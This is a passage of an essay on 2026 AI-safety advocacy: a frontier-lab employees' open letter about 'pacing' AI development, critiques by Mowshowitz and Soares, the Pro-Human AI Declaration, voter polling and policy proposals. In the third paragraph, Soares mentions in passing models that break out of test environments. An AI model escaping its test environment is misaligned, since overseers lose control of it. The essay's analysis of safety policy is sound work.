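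Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the letter's wording was masterly. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he points to three choices that made signing easier: the letter calls for preparation rather than action, uses "pace" instead of "pause" or "slow down", and avoids spelling out the existential threat. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

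Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter that the world may urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Vie McCoy promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever" and called this "the first of this sort of letter that I find meaningfully reasonable". Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic named risks to labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment, and asked for binding regulation now. All four could sign because the letter does not specify how much AI development should slow, for how long or who would order it.

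Soares thought the letter was progress but too soft, and went through it clause by clause. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would look foolish if they began by promising better commutes. His most useful objection was to the phrase "address emerging risks", which the public may take to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity. Soares wanted the letter to ask for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

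Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and says this was deliberate. He would have preferred Soares's sentence, but thinks the word "stop" would have led many people not to sign. That seems right, given what McCoy and Moore wrote. But the ambiguity is a problem for readers outside the companies. A legislator who learns that more than a thousand insiders signed may not realise that some of them fear the end of humanity, because the letter does not mention that fear.

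### What followed

Nobody can show that the superintelligence statement slowed any company. Nine months after its publication, the employees reported in their letter that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The statement's clearest achievement is that its demand reappears almost word for word in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Teachers' unions and religious groups that might never have written such a sentence have now endorsed it. Fixed wording allows a demand to pass from one coalition to another without losing its meaning, and allows people to check later whether a politician has kept to it.

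More organisations support the declaration, but its effect is even harder to find. It cannot have influenced the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws, because that vote took place six months before the New Orleans meeting. Five days after publishing the declaration, the Future of Life Institute announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from companion apps, which officials must have been discussing beforehand. The institute also planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", which began in five states before the declaration appeared. As a charity, the institute cannot endorse candidates, and Nguyen found it unclear how the declaration would influence elections.

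The institute's own polling suggests that the principles are popular. In February 2026 it showed 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements and asked which they preferred. Of these voters, 73 per cent chose protecting children from manipulative AI, and 69 per cent chose prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. The two were almost equally popular, given a margin of error of about 3 points on each figure. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the message trials in which extinction came last, because the questions were different. Choosing between two statements takes little effort, and a person can want superintelligence prohibited out of concern for jobs rather than fear of extinction.

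The poll also did not ask voters to choose between principles, and a long list helps least with such choices. The declaration calls for independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous AI system that might be hard to control, and also says AI monopolies must be avoided. A thorough review might take a year and cost millions of dollars. Google could afford that more easily than a new company, so strict reviews could leave the market to a few giants. Soares would presumably accept this if it reduced the risk of extinction. Whittaker might not, and both could quote the declaration in support. A senator could also support 32 of the principles, leave out the prohibition on superintelligence, and claim to be almost entirely on the coalition's side. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in April that AI safety's new allies did not necessarily share its most extreme fears.

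The employees' letter drew a quicker response. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". But the Hugging Face attack had badly shaken him, so he might have said this without the letter. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a step towards the kind of research the signatories wanted to be able to slow. This did not break any promise, since the letter had asked for tools from the government and had not asked the companies to do anything. A New York Assembly member nevertheless told Axios that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do "the very opposite" (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

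Policy writers have since had to decide what "pace" means. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when AI systems above a certain level of capability are developed, and concentrates on existential risk. The think tank IFP proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safety research, or into running existing models and building new applications. Either proposal would be consistent with the letter. But under IFP's version, a company could respond by selling more chatbots and using just as much electricity, which would not reduce the environmental risks that Surraco gave as a reason for signing.
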